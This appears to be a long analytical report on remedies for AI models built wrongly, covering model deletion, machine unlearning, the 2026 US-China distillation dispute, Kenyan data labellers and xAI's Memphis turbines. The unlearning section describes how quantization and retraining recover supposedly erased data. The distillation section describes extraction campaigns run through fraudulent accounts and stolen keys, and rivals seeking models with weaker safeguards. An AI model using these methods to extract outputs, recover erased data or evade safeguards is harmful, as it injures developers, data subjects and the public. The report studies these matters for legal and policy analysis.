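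A more recent case shows that a company may delete models without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, settled with the FTC in March 2026. The agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing and, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains, could not impose a fine for a first offence of this type. In April, almost twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified that it had deleted them and told a member of Congress, Lori Trahan, that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

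### Why large language models are harder to reach

All of these cases involved specialised products. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* points out that the FTC could in principle do the same to a large language model trained on improperly obtained data. That would be more difficult for several reasons.

The FTC's cases mostly rested on a broken promise to customers or on the law that protects children's data. A developer that copies strangers' web pages has usually made no promise to those people. The United States also has no general federal law that requires a legal basis for processing personal data, so conduct that breaches the GDPR may give the FTC no grounds to act.

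Most of the companies also agreed to deletion in a settlement. A leading AI developer has more to lose from deletion and can afford to litigate for years. OpenAI did so in Rome over a fine that was trivial compared with the value of its models. Private claimants have not had more success in getting models deleted. Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated files but no models.

The Board says European regulators can order a developer to erase part of its dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. But the order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider how many people's data is involved, how serious the breach was, and whether the order is technically and financially feasible. A developer can therefore argue that its model is too expensive to delete. This argument is uncomfortable because it gives the most protection to the companies that spent the most on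 training, but a regulator cannot ignore it when hospitals and schools use the model every day.

### Retraining and unlearning

Regulators can also consider gentler remedies, such as retraining, which the Board mentions. If the developer removes the unlawful data and trains again from the start, the new model cannot have learned anything from that data. But retraining can be expensive. If training a model costs €200 million and one person a week successfully demands erasure, retraining each time would cost more than €10 billion a year.

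*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a letter, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. But each model learns from far less data, which is a serious drawback for a large language model. It is more practical to leave the letter out of the next model, which most developers will train within months anyway, and then withdraw the old one.

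Other unlearning methods take far less computation. For instance, a developer might adjust the weights to make the correct continuation of the clinic's letter less likely, while training on other text to keep the model's general abilities. But the model can still contain the information after it stops giving the answer.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) shows that quantizing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, the models tested still had, on average, 21 per cent of the knowledge that was supposed to be gone. Storing the weights in four bits each raised the figure to 83 per cent.

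Quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Four bits allow only 16 values, which are about 0.13 apart if spread evenly between −1 and 1. Unlearning might change a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, but both numbers round to 0.47, so the change is lost. Methods that preserve a model's other abilities are especially vulnerable because they change the weights very little.

Deeb and Roger deliberately tried to recover unlearned information in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, trained the model again on some of those facts, and tested it on the others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help in working out the rest. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

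These results matter a great deal for a model that people can download, because users routinely quantize such models to run them on ordinary computers, and one of them could bring back the patient's letter without meaning to. That model would be hard to call anonymous under the Board's test. Unlearning combined with a filter protects the patient better when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because users cannot change its weights there, at least until someone steals them. Both experiments are from 2024, and newer unlearning methods may remove more, but a regulator should see the results of attacks like these before accepting that they do.

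### Deterrence and proportion

The best argument for deletion is that fines are often too small and too rare to change what developers do. PPC Land, citing EDPB figures, reports that only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a start-up with few sales can be fined at most €20 million, however valuable its model is.

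Suppose such a start-up can save €40 million by ignoring the law on personal data, and expects the finished model to earn €500 million. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught, a €20 million fine costs it €2 million on average, so breaking the law is profitable. If the regulator would instead delete the model before it earned anything, the average loss would be €50 million, and obeying the law would be cheaper. The threat of deletion works only if the regulator acts quickly. A company in Clarifai's position, which loses its models twelve years later, has already had most of the benefit.

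The argument against deletion is that the penalty depends on the model's value and hardly at all on how serious the wrong was. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, a model developed "in part" with unlawful data must be deleted, whether that data made up half of the training set or a millionth of it. Deletion also harms outsiders. The hospital in Ghent would lose a tool it had checked carefully, and the patients whose letters the developer copied would gain little if the model had never memorised them. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), an American law review article, makes the related objection that AI systems depend on a chain of companies that supply and adapt data and models, so destroying one company's model can affect others that seem unconnected to the case.

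A regulator that thinks deletion is excessive may also leave the model alone, and then the threat of deletion deters nobody. Deletion is easiest to defend when the unlawful data accounts for much of the model's value and few other people rely on the model. Everalbum's face recognition is a good example, because the company built it from its customers' photos.

A few thousand letters among billions of web pages warrant a milder remedy than immediate deletion. A regulator could require Heron's developer to block the letters immediately, leave them out of its next model and withdraw the current one by a fixed date. It could also fine the developer more than it saved by not obtaining data lawfully. The hospital would have time to switch models, and the regulator could still order immediate deletion if the developer missed the date.

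## Models trained on a rival's outputs: the distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the technique is generally lawful. American developers object when Chinese competitors distil theirs without permission, often through false accounts. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The six companies' models remain available, and American firms build products on them.

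### What one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. In the fullest version of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. After the words "The patient has a", the teacher might give "fever" 0.6, "cough" 0.3 and "rash" 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

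A paying customer usually sees only the words the teacher model outputs, so an outside developer collects many answers and trains on them as ordinary text. Answers that include reasoning steps are especially valuable, which is one reason Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from users.

Even a small number of a rival's answers can help train a model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

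OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China. A developer that pays for its own account and trains a rival model on the outputs may break its contract without deceiving anyone. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale campaigns, which it says typically rely on fake accounts, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys.

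### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of widely distilling its models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

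The numbers soon grew. Anthropic gives these totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
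| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company was most active. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, and its customers thought the answers came from its own Kimi model. Some requests contained internal code and working passwords. If this is true, the companies wronged those customers, whether or not they also wronged Anthropic, by sending confidential material to a foreign company without telling them.

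Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A safety tester who examined only the finished Kimi model would not have had that evidence. Anthropic had it on its own servers, whereas the writers who sued Anthropic had to go to court to learn which books the company had downloaded.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

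The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least some of those dates are wrong. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first release of R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain why the list includes them.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked that accusation in July, noting that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The timing makes it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3, but it could have contributed less, because developers can add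 distilled answers late in training. Some customers also seem to have had access to Fable before July, since *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic was restoring access after the US government lifted export controls. The dates don't show whether Moonshot used data from older Claude models.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. In private talks in July, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting if the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete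 commitment.

### How much of the models' quality comes from distillation

The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

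The number of exchanges cannot settle this. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is 1 per cent of the data for a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, but it would be an enormous amount for post-training, for which the Shanghai researchers used only 10,750 examples. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

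A fair test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that distillation helped these companies considerably, but not that it explains most of their progress.

### Claims over contracts, computers and secrets

A developer that wants to sue over distillation can most easily prove breach of contract, if the defendant accepted the developer's terms. But many Chinese users reach Claude through resellers, some of which sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, according to Uren. A company that buys those logs may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A contract also gives Anthropic no claim against a stranger who downloads the distilled model.

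American courts may not enforce every contract term that bars using a model's outputs to train a rival. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which copied public posts and sold them. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system. Anthropic could argue that this reasoning does not apply to Claude's replies, because they are not public posts.

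Laws against computer misuse fit the stolen keys better. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, which a person who logs in with someone else's stolen key plainly lacks. The Act is harder to apply to a paying customer who uses the answers for a forbidden purpose, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a police officer did not break this law by searching, for an improper reason, a database he was entitled to use.

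To claim a trade secret, a developer must show that the information was secret, that its secrecy made it valuable, and that the developer took reasonable steps to protect it. An answer sent to a customer is hardly secret. In 2020, however, a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be theft of the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something about a model that no single answer does. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for a trade secret, since Anthropic deliberately withholds it.

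Copyright offers much less. US law protects only works with a human author, and a model's answer normally has none. If anyone contributed enough to count as the author, it would probably be whoever wrote the prompts, in these cases the company doing the distilling. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have also assigned any rights in the outputs to the customer. The experts Shen quotes therefore have good grounds for saying that outputs are not copyrighted, though this does not settle the other claims.

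### Infringing goods

Most of these claims concern how a company got the rival model's answers. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also covers the resulting product. It defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing significantly benefits from a trade secret unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed.

Suppose a tyre maker bribes a competitor's engineer for the exact temperatures at which to cure rubber. The tyres do not contain the secret, and they may be identical to tyres from a company that worked out the temperatures for itself. A court can still ban their sale and order them recalled or destroyed, because the EU Trade Secrets Directive does not require goods to contain what was stolen. An importer is also liable if it knew, or should have known, that the maker had used the secret unlawfully. By contrast, Getty lost its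 copyright claim in London because Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs.

A distilled model could fall under this rule, but a court would have to accept that a downloadable model counts as "goods", which the directive does not define. The directive also allows people to study and test a product on the market unless they are under a valid duty not to. Terms of service might create that duty, and a company that used stolen keys would struggle to describe its conduct as ordinary testing.

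Proving a significant benefit may be even harder. Suppose a student model scores 50 on a coding test before distillation, 67 after training on Claude's answers alone, and 70 after training on both the answers and Claude's hidden reasoning. If only the hidden reasoning is a trade secret, the secret accounts for 3 of the 20 points gained, which a judge might not consider significant. The claimant would also need the defendant's training records to make this comparison.

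Even then, the court must weigh the interests of everyone affected, including the public, before imposing a ban. A company that adopted the model with no reason to suspect its origin can ask to pay compensation instead, if a ban would do it disproportionate harm. A company that adopted it after reading the September advisory would have a weaker case. A claim under the directive is most likely to succeed against a model that depends heavily on hidden reasoning obtained with stolen keys, and least likely against one built from ordinary answers.

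American law has a similar remedy for physical goods. In 2011 an appeals court upheld a ban on importing railway wheels from a Chinese manufacturer that had used an American company's secret process. But in 2015 the same court held that the agency responsible for such bans has no power over files sent electronically. An import ban might therefore cover a model shipped on a hard drive but not the same model when someone downloads it.

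### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the American developers point out that these companies trained models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The critics argue that if training on a book isn't stealing, training on Claude's outputs isn't either.

Anthropic could reply that it objects to the fraud rather than to learning from its models' outputs. This position is coherent and resembles Alsup's ruling that training on books was lawful but keeping a pirated library was not. But it supports only a limited remedy. Anthropic paid a settlement in that case and kept its models, so by the same standard Alibaba might owe compensation for the false accounts without having to withdraw its Qwen models.

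A developer might also reply that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher. Many authors say the same about books written by AI, and their legal position is stronger in one respect, because copyright protects novels but generally not Claude's answers. A developer that rejects the authors' argument about competition cannot easily use it against Moonshot.

Anthropic's critics can be inconsistent too. Someone who thinks developers need permission to train on a novelist's work cannot consistently dismiss Anthropic's complaint just because Anthropic behaved badly first. They could still give the novelist's claim more weight, because a person wrote the novel.

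The Chinese ministry says that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions. Whether this is a double standard depends on permission. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights under licences that allow others to build on them, so an American company that follows the licence has the developer's consent, unlike a company that uses a stolen key.

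### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk because distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is partly because a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is often a separate program running beside the model, so training on the model's answers does not copy it. The student can learn to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep them.

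By September Anthropic was saying outright that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. It reported from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. Its explanation is that better general reasoning helps with almost every task. This is plausible, but Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders would need the experimental details to judge the size of the effect.

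A model's safeguards can limit what rivals gain by training on its outputs. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity when safeguards made the answers less useful, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

The student's developer can also add its own safeguards. Testers can check for these by asking the finished model for dangerous help, without knowing what data it was trained on. If Kimi reliably refused such requests, Anthropic's safety objection to it would largely disappear, but Anthropic could still complain about the false accounts. If a model can be downloaded, users can remove its safeguards, whether or not it was distilled.

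### American firms use the models anyway

The models have stayed on the American market despite the accusations. Hsiao reports that by July 2026, five months after Anthropic's first accusations, prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access, arguing that losing it would make them less competitive. Chen and Li also cite OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, where four of the five most used models worldwide in early September were Chinese.

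A start-up benefits immediately from a cheap and capable model, while the alleged wrong was done to a large competitor that may also be one of its suppliers. Few buyers would be as indifferent if the developer had taken their own customers' data.

The agencies mainly recommend that American developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers sent to those accounts, and share information about the campaigns. These measures might make the next model harder to distil, but they do nothing about the existing Qwen and Kimi models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

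Uren writes that in June the US government was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with China. The blacklist restricts American exports to the listed companies, so it would not by itself have stopped an American start-up from running a DeepSeek model it had already downloaded.

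## Harm to workers and neighbours: data labelling in Kenya and power turbines in Memphis

In 2021 and 2022 workers in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse, torture and murder, mostly for less than $2 an hour, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Since 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has run dozens of gas turbines without air permits in and around Memphis, Tennessee, to power the data centres behind its chatbot Grok. The labellers and the turbines' neighbours mostly depend on employment and pollution law, because they have nothing of theirs to find in ChatGPT or Grok, whereas an author or a patient can sometimes find their own words in a model. The EU has adopted a law that bars products made with forced labour, however safe they are, but it is doubtful whether it would cover a model.

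### Labelling text for OpenAI's filter

GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, often produced violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to check that text by hand, so OpenAI built a detector, a separate AI program that learns from examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to recognise similar text. The detector could block ChatGPT's worst answers before users saw them and help remove such text from the training data of later models.

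*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, beginning in November 2021. About three dozen workers labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what they told him.

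| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover offices, benefits and managers.

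OpenAI ultimately valued the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying every worker another $2 an hour would have cost $24,000 and at least doubled most workers' take-home pay. OpenAI was negotiating with investors at a valuation of $29 billion when the article appeared, so it could easily have afforded the raise.

All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and would see only a limited amount of explicit material.

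Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Employees told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, TIME's recent article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to jobs without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One said they had told managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

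### Lawsuits, unions and studies since 2022

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work on language and content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. The decision protected its staff from disturbing material, but other companies still needed people to read it.

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a content moderators' union. That July, four former workers on the ChatGPT project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, said he had read up to 700 passages a day, which is nearly three times the highest figure in Perrigo's article and ten times Sama's figure. Kenyan data labellers have since founded their own association.

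The main lawsuits in Kenya come from Facebook moderators, not from the people who labelled text for OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo's earlier article on Facebook with leading to one of these lawsuits. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and Sama had employed the moderators. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases proceed. By then more than two years had passed since the first moderator sued, and no court had decided whether Meta owed him anything. A suit against OpenAI would also raise the question of who is responsible, because OpenAI likewise hired Sama and not the workers themselves.

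The moderators' lawyers also produced the most detailed medical evidence. A Nairobi doctor, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, which he rated severe or extremely severe in 81 per cent of cases. But they were suing for compensation, there was no comparison group, and many had watched videos of killings, which may affect people differently from text. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in several countries, including Kenya, for a 2025 report and recorded dozens of cases of anxiety, depression and similar harm. Neither group was a random sample, so the findings are good evidence that the work can injure people, but they don't show how often it does.

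Developers now have ways to use fewer human labels. Chen and colleagues mention Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, doing some of the work people did before. It is harder to tell whether pay has improved. OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing companies it used in 2023, and Anthropic promises fair pay in its system cards but gives no rates.

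### When the harmful work makes the model safer

The Kenyan labellers made ChatGPT safer. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 requests for violent sexual text, and adding a detector trained on the labellers' work reduces the number the chatbot complies with from 400 to 12. The tester would rightly count this in favour of releasing the chatbot.

The labellers' bad conditions would affect the test result only if they led to careless work. A labeller who reads 250 passages in nine hours has about two minutes for each, and some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. A tester might notice the effects of careless labelling, such as a filter missing certain kinds of abuse. But a poorly written labelling guide could have the same effects, so the tester still would not learn how the workers were treated.

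Protecting millions of users from disturbing text was a good reason for OpenAI to have a few dozen people read it, but it does not justify the terms they worked under. Firefighters also take risks for other people's benefit, and a city that refused to pay for their breathing equipment could not excuse itself by pointing to the lives they saved. The workers' consent does not fully justify those terms either, if they could not get the counselling that was supposed to come with the job.

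Removing the filter now would expose users to abuse without helping the workers. They are owed treatment and fair pay, and OpenAI could provide both without changing ChatGPT. Refusing to buy such labour would not necessarily help them either, as Sama's employees found when they lost their bonuses or jobs.

### How xAI powered its data centres

In 2024 xAI turned a disused factory in South Memphis into a data centre called Colossus 1. A second, Colossus 2, followed elsewhere in the city, near the Mississippi border. The electricity grid could not supply either quickly enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

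Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' energy committee, described the sequence of events in a letter to Musk that is hostile but relies heavily on court exhibits. Pallone (2026) counts at least 16 turbines at Colossus 1 by June 2024 and 35 at the peak. The county health department said the turbines were exempt from permits but did not specify the exemption. The company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it in July. A county board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, according to the Tri-State Defender.

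For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. In August 2025 its consultant told the state regulator that it planned to have 16, but there were 18 by the end of that month. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the regulator counted 46 in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July. By then the turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) traces one of the higher counts to the regulator's emails. xAI, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, had said in January that it was running 27.

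### Pollution and noise

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Estimated emissions for Southaven rose with the number of turbines.

| Date in 2026 | Turbines | Nitrogen oxides they could emit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| April | 27 | 1,700 tons |
| May | 33 | 2,508 tons |
| July | At least 60 | About 5,000 tons |

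The first two estimates come from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation that is suing xAI, and the third from a court exhibit that Pallone cites. All three are calculations of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of what they emitted or of what people nearby inhaled. Actual emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle. American permit rules are based on potential emissions because they are meant to get pollution controls in place before a plant starts up.

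The area already had dirty air. The American Lung Association gave the counties around Memphis and Southaven an F for ozone, the main component of smog. The grade for Memphis's county covers 2022 to 2024, before the Southaven turbines arrived, so it is not evidence of their effect. Added pollution is more dangerous for people who already have asthma. According to Stanciuc, about 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by some of the NAACP's lawyers, the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is one mile away.

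The noise is easier to attribute to xAI. Neighbours told Gaffney they hear a constant drone, like an aeroplane that never leaves, which a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce. Taylor Logsdon, whose children say it keeps them awake, is one of three residents suing over the noise. xAI has also treated its neighbours poorly, whatever the courts decide about the permits. Krystal Polk, whose family has owned land beside the site for generations, said a public utility visited several times before building a gas plant nearby. She said xAI never came to the door, but its representatives have repeatedly stopped her relatives near their own property to ask what they were doing.

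### Are the turbines mobile?

The US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds or runs a major stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant. Vehicles and other mobile sources fall under separate rules. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI says it relied on that view. William Jerome, a member of Southaven's city council, defended the company to Gaffney: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

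In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a new rule that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources. Nearly two weeks later, a reporter's thermal drone images showed turbines running without permits at Southaven (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). The NAACP sued in April and in May asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. It argued that there is nothing mobile about machines that each weigh 200,000 pounds and are more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*).

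The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down Grok's power would threaten innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four privately owned leading models able to support national security work. Mississippi's governor warned that a shutdown would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", according to Our Tupelo. These arguments about the value of Grok and its data centres might persuade a judge to allow time for installing pollution controls, but they are irrelevant to whether a turbine on a trailer is a vehicle.

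On 19 October the court ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes the court's finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gives the government power to end the case. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that within days the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the case.

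On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the Mississippi regulator's opinion did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She also rejected the argument that the Constitution forbids private groups from bringing such suits. The ruling rejected xAI's main defence, but the NAACP still has to prove that the company broke the law. If it does, xAI could have to install pollution controls and pay up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

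xAI has agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines, the newest by July 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). A permanent plant with 41 turbines will replace them. The state's permit board approved the plant in March 2026, and the NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed in April. The board upheld its approval after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

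Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, by xAI's own figures, the permanent plant could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants and 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The NAACP cites a study that puts the health damage from the plant's fine particles at $30 million to $44 million a year. The plant's air pollutants would still total far less than the 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides alone that the temporary turbines could emit. A power plant with a permit can still do harm, but the permit process gives regulators a chance to insist on cleaner equipment before the plant starts running.

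### Electricity for training and for users

Only part of this pollution comes from building models, because answering users' questions, which is part of deployment, also takes electricity. Colossus 1 and 2 do both kinds of work, for xAI and other companies. Gaffney reports that Grok's training has moved to Colossus 2 and that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites. According to measuredai in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor, which makes coding tools, did part of the training for its Composer model on Colossus 2.

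A fair way to divide the pollution is by computing time. Suppose the turbines emit 400 tons of nitrogen oxides in a month, and Grok's training takes 60 per cent of the computing time, Grok's users take 25 per cent and other companies take the rest. Then 240 tons come from Grok's development, 100 from its deployment and 60 from other companies' work, though the neighbours are exposed to pollution from all three.

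When a company decides whether to release a model, the pollution from training it has already happened, and withholding the model would not undo it. Most of the pollution from serving users is still to come, and it will grow if the model is popular. The company could reduce it by running the model somewhere with cleaner power. Someone assessing only future harm would therefore have a reason to examine the turbines, even while ignoring how the model was trained.

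Renting also means that the companies that benefit from the turbines don't run them. The NAACP has sued xAI and its subsidiary, but not Anthropic or Cursor. OpenAI was in a similar position in Kenya because it bought the labels but left pay and counselling to Sama.

### Employment law, pollution law and product bans

Someone looking for a remedy in these cases has three main kinds of law to consider.

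| Law | Who has to comply | Possible orders | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan employment law | The employer, and perhaps its client | Back pay and compensation | None |
| US Clean Air Act | Whoever runs the turbines | Pollution controls, shutdown and daily penalties | None directly, though a shutdown could delay training |
| EU Forced Labour Regulation | Companies that sell the product in the EU or export it | A ban on sale, withdrawal and disposal | Removal from the EU market, if a model counts as a product |

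Employment law offers the most to an individual victim, because a worker who wins a case receives the money. Penalties under the Clean Air Act mostly go to the US Treasury, so the neighbours' main benefit would be cleaner air, which may well be worth more to them than a small payment.

The EU adopted the Forced Labour Regulation in 2024, and it is due to apply from December 2027. It bars companies from selling a product in the EU, or exporting it from there, if anyone used forced labour at any stage of making it. The ban applies even if the product is safe and identical to one from a well-run factory. The European Commission investigates suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities investigate it within the EU. If they find a violation, they can order the company to withdraw the product from sale and dispose of it, but customers can keep what they have already bought.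 The company can have the ban lifted once it shows that it has removed forced labour from its supply chain.

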